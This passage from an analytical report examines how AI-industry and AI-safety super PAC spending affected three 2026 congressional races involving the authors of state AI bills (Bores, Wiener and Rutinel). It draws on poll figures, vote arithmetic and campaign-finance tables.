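No AI super PAC attacked Lasher, which makes him a useful comparison. In Hart's poll, 37% of voters viewed each man positively, but 17% viewed Bores negatively, compared with 6% for Lasher. Public Policy Polling found 25% favourable to each, with 19% unfavourable to Bores and 9% to Lasher. By early spring, the share of the district's Democrats who disliked Bores was about 10 percentage points higher than the share who disliked Lasher, and the attacks are the most obvious reason.

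But Bores still led Lasher, by five points in Hart's poll and by one in Public Policy Polling's, even though more people disliked him. More people also knew who he was, and some of those who liked him were ready to vote for him. Among voters in Hart's poll who were familiar with all four main candidates, Bores led Lasher 38% to 24%. That group had at most about 170 people, because more than half of the sample didn't know Lasher. They were also unusually well informed, and might have liked a former engineer who wrote laws even if nobody had attacked him.

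Comparing Hart's poll with Honan's, taken a month later, doesn't show whether the attack ads hurt Bores. Negative views of him rose from 17% to 42%, but negative views of Lasher rose even more, from 6% to 38%, and those of Schlossberg and Conway rose by at least 15 points. Honan's method evidently produced more negative answers about everyone.

By late February, Public Policy Polling had Bores at 31% among voters aged 18 to 45 but only 10% among those over 65. Older people see more television advertising, but that may not explain the gap, because the younger voters had heard more about Bores and 58% of each group described what they had heard as mostly negative. The younger voters still liked him, by 40% to 10%. Perhaps they cared more about AI or gave less weight to Nadler's endorsement. The poll's age groups are small, but the precinct results and AARP's poll also suggest that Bores did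 better with younger voters.

### How many votes the attacks had to move

Based on the final count, the attacks decided the race if they persuaded at least 2,152 people to vote for Lasher instead of Bores. Each switch changes the gap by two votes, because Bores loses one and Lasher gains one. Without 2,152 switches, Bores would have won by 39,789 votes to 39,788. That many people is 2% of everyone who voted and a little over 5% of those who would otherwise have chosen Bores.

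An ad that sends a voter from Bores to Schlossberg, or persuades that voter to stay home, changes the gap between Bores and Lasher by only one vote. If the attacks worked only this way, they would have needed to take 4,304 votes from Bores, or about 10% of his potential supporters. This may be closer to how they worked, since Think Big's ads criticized Bores without giving voters a particular reason to prefer Lasher. Presumably, though, some of the voters Bores lost to the ads switched to Lasher, while others chose another candidate or stayed home.

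Leading the Future's $8 million comes to about $74 for every person who voted. If the attacks caused exactly the 2,152 switches from Bores to Lasher needed to change the result, each switch cost about $3,700. If they only took votes away from Bores without adding any to Lasher's total, each of the 4,304 lost votes cost about $1,860. Those prices are high, but a donor with $8 million to spend on one seat could afford them, and switching one voter in 50 would have been enough.

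On the other side, AI-linked groups spent about $478 for each vote Bores received. The figure for Lasher is about $238 counting only the Bloomberg-backed super PAC, and $429 counting the money spent against Bores as well. These averages don't show what another vote would have cost either man. Most of their voters would have backed them without seeing a particular ad. Conway finished fifth with 6,588 votes, and his campaign's spending through June 3 came to about $870 for each of them.

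The attacks quite possibly moved 2% of voters. Whether they cost Bores the seat also depends on what else would have been different without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacks moved 5,000 voters from Bores to Lasher, and that the advertising in his defence moved 3,000 back. Without the attacks but with the same supporting advertising, Bores would have gained 10,000 votes on Lasher and won by 5,697. Without either, he would have gained only 4,000 and lost by 303.

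The second version is closer to what would probably have happened. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted AI regulation, and Public First's network began spending for Bores after the attacks had begun. Bores might have raised some of that money anyway because he wrote the bill, but probably far less than $18 million. If the super PAC had stayed out of the race, he would not have faced the Palantir ads, but most of his defenders would have stayed out too.

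The effect of the publicity is harder to measure. People who disliked the attack ads still learned Bores's name from them, and national reporters wrote about him because a super PAC had singled him out. Calvin's argument is strongest on this point. It is weaker when he treats Leading the Future's failure to celebrate the result as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible. The group had just helped elect another supporter of the RAISE Act, so it had other reasons to keep quiet.

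Lasher might well have won whatever the AI groups did. In March, when no poll had him above 19% and most of the money was still unspent, Transformer reported that prediction markets made him a clear favourite. Bettors had presumably taken Nadler's endorsement into account, but some may also have expected the attacks on Bores to work, so the odds don't isolate the endorsement's effect. Rogelberg also described Lasher as the expected winner.

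Bores lost precincts on the Upper East Side, near his Assembly district, where he should have been strongest. The attacks may have damaged him among people who had once supported him. But Bloomberg and Hochul were also telling voters there to choose Lasher, and older residents had been unenthusiastic about Bores since at least February. Precinct totals can't show which of these factors mattered most.

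### The author and the co-sponsor

Voters who wanted strict rules for AI companies could also choose Lasher. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, Rogelberg reports. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he couldn't think of one, although Lasher wanted a moratorium on new data centres and Bores did not.

A week before the vote, Carson, whose network was paying for Bores's advertisements, told the Associated Press that Bores's opponent, Lasher, was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would win either way. The network still spent about $15 million to help Bores win. That makes sense if its purpose was to protect a bill's author from punishment, as Carson had said, but it gave voters no strong reason to care which man won.

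Lasher could therefore offer voters the policy without the donors. He made that argument in the debates and again in his victory speech, promising to ignore both AI companies when it came to "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". This was an easy promise for a co-sponsor to make, since no AI company had spent heavily to help or stop him, partly because he hadn't led the bill. Bores couldn't have made the same promise without accounting for the groups that were defending him.

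Bores lost, but writing the RAISE Act probably left him in a stronger position overall than only supporting it would have, even after the attacks it provoked. If he had only supported the bill, he would have had his union endorsements and a base on the East Side, but much less money and national attention, in a field with a Kennedy, a famous critic of Trump and Nadler's chosen successor. It is hard to believe that he would then have won 35% of the vote. His stronger position still wasn't enough to beat a rival who supported the same law and had the backing of the governor, the departing congressman and $10 million from Bloomberg.

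## What carried Wiener to victory in San Francisco?

Scott Wiener beat Connie Chan by about 11 percentage points in November, four months after Alex Bores lost in Manhattan. Wiener had written two frontier AI bills, one of which, SB 1047, was stricter than anything Bores got through the New York legislature, yet Leading the Future seems not to have targeted him. His citywide reputation, large fundraising lead and long record on housing are all good explanations for his win that have nothing to do with AI.

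### An 11-point lead in June and again in November

Wiener won 40.7% of the vote in the June 2 primary and Chan won 29.7%, which put both on the November ballot, according to Mission Local (2026). Saikat Chakrabarti finished third with 17.9%, up from about 15% in the early counts. An American Prospect article reposted by OccupySF (2026) had described Chan as a distant third in most recent public polls, and Pelosi's endorsement in May may have helped her overtake Chakrabarti.

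Wiener led Chan 57% to 43% in the first results on election night in November, with 29% of votes accounted for (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). By the next afternoon his lead had narrowed to 55.5% to 44.5%, and Chan conceded (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Officials still had ballots to count, so the final margin may differ a little.

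Wiener led Chan by 11 points both in June and when she conceded. Each had gained 14.8 points, so the supporters of the nine eliminated candidates seem to have split evenly between them. This estimate is rough, because more people vote in November and some June voters stay home. An even split is still surprising, because Chakrabarti tried to help Chan after the primary. KQED's *Saikat Chakrabarti Launches Campaign to Support Connie Chan's Bid for Congress* (2026) reported that he turned his campaign into a political action committee, Solidarity PAC, to support her. If the same people had voted both times, at least a sixth of his supporters would have had to choose Wiener.

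Wiener was already well ahead by June 2, before the televised debates about AI and the largest payment from the Public First network. Those events may have helped him hold off Chan, but whatever gave him his lead probably came earlier.

### Why the industry may have left him alone

In early May, CalMatters (2026) listed only one group making independent expenditures in the race, the super PAC Abundant Future, which was spending against Chakrabarti. Later that month, Mission Local (2026) counted three committees working for Wiener. Two were involved in LGBTQ advocacy, and the third was a tech-backed group paying for canvassing. Leading the Future does not appear in either account, or in the autumn coverage of AI money in the race. It doesn't seem to have explained its absence, so any explanation is a guess.

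Timing may have mattered. When the network announced its first target in November 2025, Newsom had already signed SB 53, but Hochul had not yet decided what to do with the RAISE Act. The network might therefore still influence the RAISE Act by attacking Bores, but attacking Wiener could only punish him for a bill that was already law.

Wiener's rivals were also unattractive to the industry. Chakrabarti wanted a federal agency to license the training of AI models, and both he and Chan favoured a moratorium on data centres. But the network attacked Bores even though his rival Lasher also wanted a moratorium.

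The simplest explanation for why the super PAC network didn't mount an expensive attack on Wiener is that he looked hard to beat. KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that he held a steady lead in the polls throughout the race. A failed attack would have made other legislators less afraid of the network's threats. After June, the network also had good reason to expect that attacking another bill author would draw millions of dollars in opposing spending.

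Unlike Bores, Wiener could not point to a real campaign against him, but his team still tried to raise money by warning of attacks. 48 Hills (2026), a progressive news site hostile to Wiener, quoted an appeal claiming that his opponents would "spend whatever it takes to stop us". The site replied that right-wing PACs were unlikely to spend money electing Chan, who was to Wiener's left on most issues.

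### $18 million against $5 million

Three weeks after the election, Zhou and Gilman (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that at least $18 million was spent to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan. Figures published during the race account for about $11.5 million of his total and $4.3 million of hers. They come mainly from Mission Local, Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess* and The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, a blog post by an advocacy group that opposed Wiener. The two campaigns' figures are for money raised, and most of the others are for money spent.

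| Source of the money | Amount | Date of the figure | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's campaign | $5.7 million | Late October | Supporting Wiener |
| Abundant Future | $887,511 | Mid-May | Opposing Chakrabarti |
| Other independent groups on Wiener's side | About $1.7 million | Mid-May | Mostly supporting Wiener |
| Families for an Affordable SF | More than $260,000 | End of March | Canvassing for Wiener |
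| Public First network | About $500,000, then a reported $3 million | August and October | Backing Wiener, though the first sum may have gone to Abundant Future |
| Chan's campaign | About $2.7 million | Mid-October | Supporting Chan |
| Outside groups for Chan in the primary | $1.2 million | Mid-May | Supporting Chan |
| Solidarity PAC | $425,000 | June | Supporting Chan |

Chan's campaign figure is an estimate. *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (Gilman and Zhou, 2026) reported that Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September but was $3 million behind overall. The missing $6.5 million on Wiener's side probably came mostly from outside groups during the general election, because his own campaign had raised only $5.7 million by a few days before the vote.

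Abundant Future's money is weak evidence that AI bills attract donors. Its backers included the crypto executive Chris Larsen, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the Yelp co-founder Jeremy Stoppelman. Mission Local describes them as wealthy tech figures who had already spent heavily against San Francisco progressives. The group reported no spending in favour of any candidate in the primary, and its attacks on Chakrabarti probably helped Chan as well as Wiener. Larsen had given Abundant Future $100,000, according to 48 Hills, and $3.51 million to the super PAC that defended Bores. The threat to Bores seems to have motivated him far more than Wiener's bills did.

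Families for an Affordable SF spent its money on canvassing, which it planned with Wiener's campaign. The two paid some of the same people. The FEC decided in 2024 that super PACs may coordinate canvassing with a candidate, though they still can't coordinate advertising. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance law, told Gazetteer SF that such open coordination was "contrary to a strong electoral system".

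Tallies of outside spending can easily miss this money. In April, Mission Local (2026) reported that Abundant Future was the only PAC that had spent on the race, although Families for an Affordable SF had spent more than $260,000 by the end of March. Mission Local probably left that group out because coordinated canvassing doesn't count as an independent expenditure. That may also explain why its total of $5.86 million for Wiener's side by mid-May is about $630,000 higher than the campaign and independent spending it listed.

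Days before the November election, Chakrabarti filed an FEC complaint accusing Wiener's campaign of coordinating improperly with a PAC, as Gilman (2026) reported in *Election Extra! Saikat Chakrabarti files illegal-coordination complaint about Scott Wiener PAC*. Shared canvassing is legal, so he would need to prove more than that. Over the summer, he had put another $1.4 million into helping Wiener's opponent, Chan, and candidates elsewhere, according to Gazetteer SF's *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF's left* (2026).

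Most of the Public First network's support came at the end of the campaign. In mid-October, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) cited a Punchbowl News report that Public First Action had put in another $3 million. That brought the network's reported support to about $3.5 million, roughly a fifth of the spending behind Wiener and less than a quarter of what the network spent on Bores. Under the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of the company's $40 million could pay for the support for Wiener.

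The earlier $500,000 may not have paid for any messages in Wiener's favour. Gazetteer SF first reported it as support for Wiener, then clarified that it had gone to a PAC supporting him. Legis1 identifies that PAC as Abundant Future. If that is right, a network set up to support AI safeguards helped pay for attacks on Chakrabarti, who wanted stricter federal control of AI than SB 53 imposed. That makes Chakrabarti's anger about super PAC money easier to understand, but it still doesn't show that Wiener weakened the bill in return.

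Unions were Chan's main institutional supporters. An article on OccupySF listed the San Francisco Labor Council, the city's building trades council and the California Federation of Labor Unions among her backers, and her website displayed the seals of 35 unions. She had promised to refuse corporate money, so labour was her only realistic source of large sums. The article suggested before the primary that the unions might be spending too little and too late.

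A money advantage of more than three to one must have helped Wiener, but the primary showed the limits of money. Chakrabarti's campaign spent about $8.85 million for 42,049 votes, or $211 each. Wiener's side spent about $61 per vote and Chan's about $25. Chakrabarti could buy name recognition, as a consultant for a pro-Chan group told Mission Local, but he was running against two people with deep ties to the city.

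### AI became a bigger issue as the race went on

Wiener released a technology platform in May. According to Mission Local, he wanted to start by making two of his California laws national, SB 53 and an earlier net neutrality law, which bars internet providers from favouring some traffic. He had taken up net neutrality in 2017, as a new state senator. AI safety was therefore part of a longer record of regulating technology companies, which voters who had never heard of a frontier model might know him for. But the summary on his campaign website, Scott Wiener for Congress, lists housing, transport, healthcare, climate change and several other subjects without mentioning AI.

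Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that by September, the campaigns were preparing their canvassers for voters' questions about AI. This is better evidence of public interest than a candidate's platform, because campaigns don't usually train canvassers to answer questions that voters aren't asking. But it doesn't show that many voters chose between Wiener and Chan based on their positions on AI.

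AI was a central subject of Wiener and Chan's October 1 debate. Miller (2026) writes in *Two progressives, one congressional seat* that both candidates rejected President Trump's suggestion that AI companies could regulate themselves, then argued over which of them voters should trust. Wiener presented SB 53 as the country's first AI safety law and said several states had "copied and pasted" it. New York's amended RAISE Act does repeat parts of SB 53 word for word. Wiener also accused Chan of having "never lifted a finger for AI safety regulation".

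Chan pointed to a 2024 city law that banned landlords from using AI to set rents. This was a weak answer because her former boss, Aaron Peskin, had written the law, and the city had not enforced it against anyone by August 2026. Wiener's bills helped him against an opponent with so little to show on AI, as any legislative record would. Bores had a harder time making the same argument because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

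Neither candidate argued that California had gone too far. Chan tried to use Wiener's industry connections against him, and the reported $3 million from Public First Action gave his opponents a larger sum to cite. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that Wiener replied in an interview with MIT Technology Review that he had earned the group's support by being the first legislator in the United States to get AI regulation passed. That can't be right as worded, since San Francisco's own rent law came earlier, but it reasonably explains why a group devoted to AI safeguards would choose him.

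During the campaign, Wiener proposed tough federal rules, which were hard to reconcile with the charge that the industry had bought him. He did not soften them after winning. In the same interview, he said "We need to slow this down," and he also backed a kill switch requirement and opposed broad preemption of state laws.

### The chatbot that parodied Chan

Wiener's campaign helped his critics in August with a website, conniechan.ai, where a chatbot played Chan and refused every idea a visitor suggested. Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic* reports that the chatbot ran on Anthropic's technology. The slogan at the top of the site was "Let's do nothing together", and visitors could ask about topics such as housing, public transit funding and police surveillance tools.

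Chan's spokesperson, Ian Krager, said the site proved that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI". The site didn't prove that, since using Anthropic's service meant, if anything, that Wiener's campaign was paying Anthropic. Krager's better objection was that a man should not put words in a woman's mouth. He also called the chatbot's answers false, with "racist and sexist undertones". Wiener's spokesperson, Joe Arellano, replied that everything in it came from Chan's record.

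The campaign also handled privacy on the site carelessly, considering that the candidate had written an AI transparency law. In its privacy policy, it asked people not to type anything sensitive, since some staff could read the conversations to fix bugs and "write better content", but it didn't put that warning on the main page or in the chat window. The campaign didn't answer Gazetteer SF's questions about privacy or the cost of the site.

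Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told Gazetteer SF that attack ads have very little effect, though people may remember an unusual one and reporters may write about it. If he is right, the chatbot mainly gave Chan's campaign a chance to repeat the "Big AI" charge.

Even this dispute was mostly about subjects other than AI. Wiener used AI to attack Chan for blocking housing and other projects, which had divided San Francisco Democrats for years. Arellano brought up the AI bills only when answering the charge about donors, saying Wiener "won't be learning on the job like Supervisor Chan".

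### Housing, taxes and Gaza

KQED calls Wiener a "bulldog" for passing legislation to encourage housing construction and mentions his support for LGBTQ rights. Both causes had brought him supporters long before he wrote an AI bill. He would be the first openly gay man to represent San Francisco in Congress. *Scott Wiener leads money race to succeed Pelosi* (Waldron, 2026) reported that contributions to his campaign rose after the city's annual Trans March.

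Wiener and Chan differed more sharply on taxes than on AI. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that Wiener opposed a one-time state tax on billionaires and a San Francisco tax on the city's wealthiest businesses. It noted that his position matched the priorities of Larsen and Tan, who were funding Abundant Future. Chan had promised to tax billionaires, and 48 Hills says she supported the city's tax on companies with highly paid chief executives.

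Wealthy tech donors therefore had good reasons to prefer Wiener even if they didn't care about AI safety. Chan's campaign could label all of this money "Big AI", but much of it came from people with an interest in taxes and city politics. Voters who disliked billionaires may not have cared about the difference.

On Israel, 48 Hills contrasted Chan's support for a Gaza ceasefire resolution with Wiener's opposition. J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, backed Wiener and in May promised $60,000 of advertising for him (J Street, 2026). Israel was still an issue in October, when both candidates clarified their positions at the debate, according to Gilman (2026), in *AI was the hot new topic at San Francisco's first congressional debate*.

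These disagreements put Wiener to Chan's right, which was useful in a race without a Republican. But Trump's supporters often attacked him, and his campaign website had a page called "Scott's MAGA Fan Club". Some Republicans may have skipped the race. The citywide totals don't show how many Republicans voted for him.

### Experience, money or the bills?

Experience was the biggest factor in Wiener's win. He had worked in San Francisco politics for about two decades and had represented the whole city in the state Senate since 2016, while Chan represented one of its 11 supervisor districts. Mission Local could find only one election Wiener had lost, the June 2016 primary for that Senate seat, when Jane Kim finished ahead of him, and he beat her that November.

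That election is a useful comparison because Kim, like Chan, was a supervisor running to Wiener's left. Wiener beat her by about two percentage points, with roughly 51% of the vote, years before he had written anything about frontier AI. Against Chan he won 55.5%. The gain of four or five points is the combined effect of ten more years in office, a large money advantage, a different opponent and his AI bills. Some of these could have offset others, so the bills might have added more than the total gain. But nothing in the totals suggests that they transformed his support.

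Wiener's early start and his money are hard to separate from his experience. In early May, CalMatters listed $3.43 million in contributions to Wiener, nearly nine times Chan's $389,000. A senator who has been winning citywide elections for a decade already has a donor list, and donors like to give to someone who will probably win. Wiener was raising more money partly because he was ahead, so the $18 million was not entirely a separate cause of his lead.

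The clearest benefit Wiener got from writing the bills was the Public First network's $3.5 million and the direct gifts from AI company employees. Most of that money arrived too late to explain the 11-point lead he already had in June. The network may have wanted to reward him for the bills and gain a grateful ally in Congress more than to rescue his campaign. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, cautions that having written the law doesn't guarantee a new member of Congress any power over AI.

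The money didn't lose Wiener many votes either. The Phoenix Project predicted in late October that the election would be close, and suggested this was because voters disliked tech moguls. It cited a poll in which only 6% of Californians had a very favourable view of the state's major tech companies, while a quarter had a very unfavourable one. But Wiener won comfortably. If only his and Chan's votes are counted, his share fell from 57.8% in June to 55.5% in November. The attacks on his donors might explain that small drop, but so might Chakrabarti's supporters moving to Chan, the more left-wing candidate.

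The bills probably helped Wiener a little but didn't win him the seat. His race shows that a Democrat can write two frontier AI bills, take money from people who want AI regulation, and still win an open House seat when the industry stays away. It isn't evidence of how he would have done under the kind of attack Bores faced.

Wiener could probably have survived an attack. To erase his 11-point lead, it would have had to move 5.5% of all voters from him to Chan, or about one in ten of his supporters. Even at the June turnout of roughly 235,000, that is nearly 13,000 people, six times as many as would have had to switch to close the gap between Bores and Lasher. Leading the Future could probably see this too. If it prefers to attack authors it has a chance of beating, a legislator with a citywide following can write a frontier AI bill at much less risk than an Assembly member whom most of the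 congressional district has never had a chance to vote for.

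## A third bill author: Manny Rutinel in Colorado

Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's AI law, looked like a much easier target than Wiener. He was 31 and had no citywide following. A committee had appointed him to a vacant seat in the Colorado House of Representatives in 2023, and he kept it in 2024 without an opponent. He still won his Democratic primary for the US House by about 26 points, a week after Bores lost, and beat a Republican incumbent in November.

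### A law about discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was not a frontier AI law. A system counted as high-risk because of its part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job. An employer that used software to sort applicants would have had to assess the software's effects, review it every year and tell applicants about it. Rejected applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human if feasible.

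SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a few developers of very large models and are meant to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. Colorado's law could have covered a small program that screened tenants, and it had no rules about biological weapons.

Rutinel was one of several legislators who led the bill. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez was a prime sponsor in that chamber, and a House committee record from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) lists Rutinel as a co-prime sponsor presenting the bill with Brianna Titone. The House received it on May 3, 2024, and passed it five days later by 41 votes to 22. As a co-prime sponsor, Rutinel did more than sign on to the bill, but he can't claim the law as his own the way Wiener can claim SB 53.

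He came closer to a frontier AI bill in 2025, with a proposal to protect whistleblowers. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model, according to the bill's text from the Colorado General Assembly (2025). It would have let workers report a substantial risk to public safety even if the company had broken no law, and sue if the company retaliated. Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that Rutinel led the effort with a Republican, Matt Soper, and gave bioweapons and attacks on public infrastructure as examples of the risks. The bill passed a committee 7–3 but died after the House repeatedly postponed the next vote.

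The 2024 law didn't last either. Its main duties were to start in February 2026, but the state put them off until June 30, which was also the day of Rutinel's primary. After a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he wouldn't enforce the law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced it, so those duties never took effect.

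The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes a law that requires documentation and notices to consumers and provides a right to human review. The law takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Rodriguez sponsored both this law and the 2024 law it replaced. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

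*Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, lists Rutinel as a co-sponsor of the replacement and records his vote for it. The House passed it 57–6, so he was not alone in retreating. But he had voted to repeal his own law, while Bores and Wiener could each point to one that had been weakened but was still on the books.

### Pope Leo and the AI companies

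Less than four weeks after the repeal, You Can Push Back, the super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, began advertising for Rutinel. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows $863,265 for television and $85,994 for digital ads, which first ran on June 8.

One of the ads opened with a clip of Pope Leo XIV, according to The Downballot's *Why the first American pope just showed up in a campaign ad*. The clip came from the speech in which he presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first major teaching document of his papacy. Leo warned of algorithms that could block people's access to healthcare and jobs because of biased data. A narrator then said a law Rutinel sponsored had "made Colorado the first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations". The ad continued, "Manny took on the AI companies—don't let them defeat him", and closed with the pope saying that AI "needs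 to be disarmed".

The clip about algorithms suited the Colorado law, since both were about discrimination. The claim about the law was defensible too, but a viewer could easily have assumed the law was still in force. The plea not to let AI companies defeat Rutinel is harder to defend, because there is no sign that they were trying to.

The Colorado Catholic Conference, which speaks for the state's bishops, objected to an ad that used the pope's "image and words to imply endorsement of Rutinel". It said that neither the Vatican nor the Church in Colorado endorsed any candidate, and it condemned his record on abortion. Colsy (2026), in *Colorado bishops object to pro-abortion Democratic using Pope Leo XIV*, notes that Rutinel had co-sponsored a law requiring student health centres to stock abortion medication. The ad was meant to lend him the pope's moral authority, but it gave the bishops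 a reason to attack him three weeks before the vote. He may have lost some Catholic support as a result, but he still won easily.

### Who paid for the other ads

His opponent, Shannon Bird, had opposed the 2024 AI bill as a state representative. Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) reports that she thought it went too far and would stifle innovation. Unlike Bores's and Wiener's voters, Democrats in this district had a leading candidate who had opposed the bill. If AI investors wanted to replace a bill's author with someone friendlier, Bird was a better prospect than Lasher.

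Yet Leading the Future and its affiliates don't appear in the published accounts of outside spending in the primary. It's unclear why. The repeal may have removed the reason to attack Rutinel, although the network kept attacking Bores after Hochul had weakened his bill. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, had also discouraged the top AI groups from spending in the race, according to a New York Times report cited in Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The race was one of the Democrats' best chances to flip a Republican seat, and Think Big had reason to stay on good terms with party leaders.

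The main outside groups were these:

| Group | Amount | Side | Known source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino Victory Fund | $2 million | Half for Rutinel, half against Bird | Public First Action gave it $2 million |
| Latino Victory Project | $1 million | For Rutinel | Undisclosed |
| Somos PAC | $1.3 million | For Rutinel | Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave $2 million through a related nonprofit |
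| Nuestro PAC | $315,000 | Against Bird | Somos PAC gave it some money |
| You Can Push Back | $977,000 | For Rutinel | Chris Larsen |
| Women Vote | About $1.3 million | Against Rutinel | Tied to Emily's List, which works to elect women |
| Pro-Choice Majority Action | About $90,000 | For Bird | Not reported |

The groups helping Rutinel spent about $5.6 million by these figures. Axios reports that women's and reproductive rights groups spent about $1.7 million for Bird, slightly more than the table shows. Rutinel's campaign had raised more than $4 million to Bird's $2.2 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

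On election night, the Sun reported that groups working to elect Latinos had provided $3 million in support for Rutinel. Transformer reported the next day that the pro-safety nonprofit Public First Action had given Latino Victory Fund $2 million. Neither group had announced the transfer before the vote, and the filing deadline came afterward. Public First's spokesperson said it hadn't paid for particular ads and that Latino Victory Fund chose what to run, but the transfer was as large as the fund's total spending on the race.

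Together, the $2 million and Larsen's $977,000 make about $3 million from people concerned with AI policy, more than half the outside support for Rutinel. The share could be higher, because former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and his wife gave Somos PAC more than its reported spending on the race. But there is no evidence that they gave because of Rutinel's AI bills.

The arrangement was legal, and Latino Victory Fund had endorsed Rutinel the previous October, before its ads began in June. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center told Transformer that such a group may also be better at turning out voters. None of that excuses hiding the source from voters, especially by a network that campaigns for accountability and transparency. Rutinel told supporters at his victory party that he wanted to get dark money out of politics (Toomer, 2026, *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th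 Congressional District*). He may not have known about the transfer, and his campaign didn't answer Transformer's questions.

Latino Victory Fund's online ads were mainly about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. One said Bird was the only Democrat who had voted for police cooperation with ICE and for "raids on schools and hospitals". The line closely follows the Rutinel campaign's *Manny Rutinel Media Kit* (2026), a public guide of the kind campaigns post to show outside groups which messages they want. Bird had voted in committee against a bill limiting cooperation with ICE. She told the Sun that she objected to a provision that could have let state workers be personally fined.

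A pro-safety group helped pay for attacks on a Democrat over ICE, only months after Think Big had attacked Bores over ICE in Manhattan. The Colorado ad was fairer, because Bird's vote was real, while Think Big never produced evidence that Bores had built technology for ICE. But donors on both sides evidently thought ICE would sway Democratic voters more than AI would.

### Why Rutinel won the primary

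By 10:30 on primary night, Rutinel had 61% of the vote and Bird 34%, according to CPR News (2026). The other 5% went to Evan Munsing, who had dropped out too late to come off the ballot.

BOLD PAC, the political arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, credited Latino voters for Rutinel's win. In Semafor's *Democratic group offers Colorado primary postmortem* (2026), it argued that identity had decided the race, rather than national ideological labels. BOLD PAC exists to elect Hispanic candidates, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, but Rutinel had made much the same case to voters. He and Bird agreed on nearly everything, the Sun reported, and he argued that the district should have a Latino representative. About 40% of its residents are Latino, and it had elected only Latino representatives.

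Identity can't fully explain his win, though. Suppose Latinos cast 40% of the primary vote, which is probably too high because the population figure includes children and non-citizens. If all of them had chosen Rutinel, he would have needed about 35% of everyone else to reach 61%. If 80% of them had, he would have needed 48% of everyone else.

His fundraising lead would have helped with both groups, as would his endorsement from Ken Salazar, the first Latino to represent Colorado in the Senate. Rutinel had also moved towards the centre, backing away from a fracking ban and from Medicare for All, which would replace private health insurance with a public programme. He had been the favourite in prediction markets since December, six months before most of the AI-linked advertising appeared, so the ads probably didn't create his lead, though they may have widened his margin.

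Axios counted $265,000 in direct gifts to Rutinel from employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Transformer traced more than $160,000 of his donations to Anthropic employees alone. Some of these donors may have cared as much about animal welfare as about his AI bills. Rutinel had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts both AI safety and animal welfare among its main causes. In January, a post on the movement's online forum recommended supporting him for his work on farmed animals.

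Bird tried to use the money against him. Her campaign wrote in its message guide that his contributors didn't represent Democratic values, and she told Axios, "Our district isn't for sale." She lost by 26 points. Her loss is weak evidence against the idea that AI money repels Democratic voters, since they didn't know about the $2 million from Public First Action and the attack might have worked better if they had.

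### Meat and oil in November

Rutinel beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, on November 3. The Associated Press called the race that night in *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026), and Doerfler (2026) described the victory as decisive in *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win*. The district had previously been close, electing a Democrat by fewer than 1,600 votes in 2022 and Evans by fewer than 2,500 in 2024.

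AI seems to have played little part in the campaign. Republicans began attacking Rutinel on primary night as a "lifelong vegan and Green New Deal activist", and the main subjects had changed little by the end. *Colorado Dem Manny Rutinel Flip Flops on Meat and Oil* (Barton, 2026), published by a conservative news site, presented the result as the victory of a former campaigner against meat and oil who had played down his past. Rutinel attacked Evans over cuts to Medicaid and food aid.

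Rutinel and Evans both claimed to support AI guardrails, so AI was a less useful dividing line between them than healthcare. In September, a House subcommittee passed a bill by Evans to promote American open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. His office's *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) presented it as a way to compete with China while encouraging "commonsense guardrails". Evans was also defending one of the most competitive seats in the country, so he could easily have lost it even if AI had not been an issue.

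### What three races can prove

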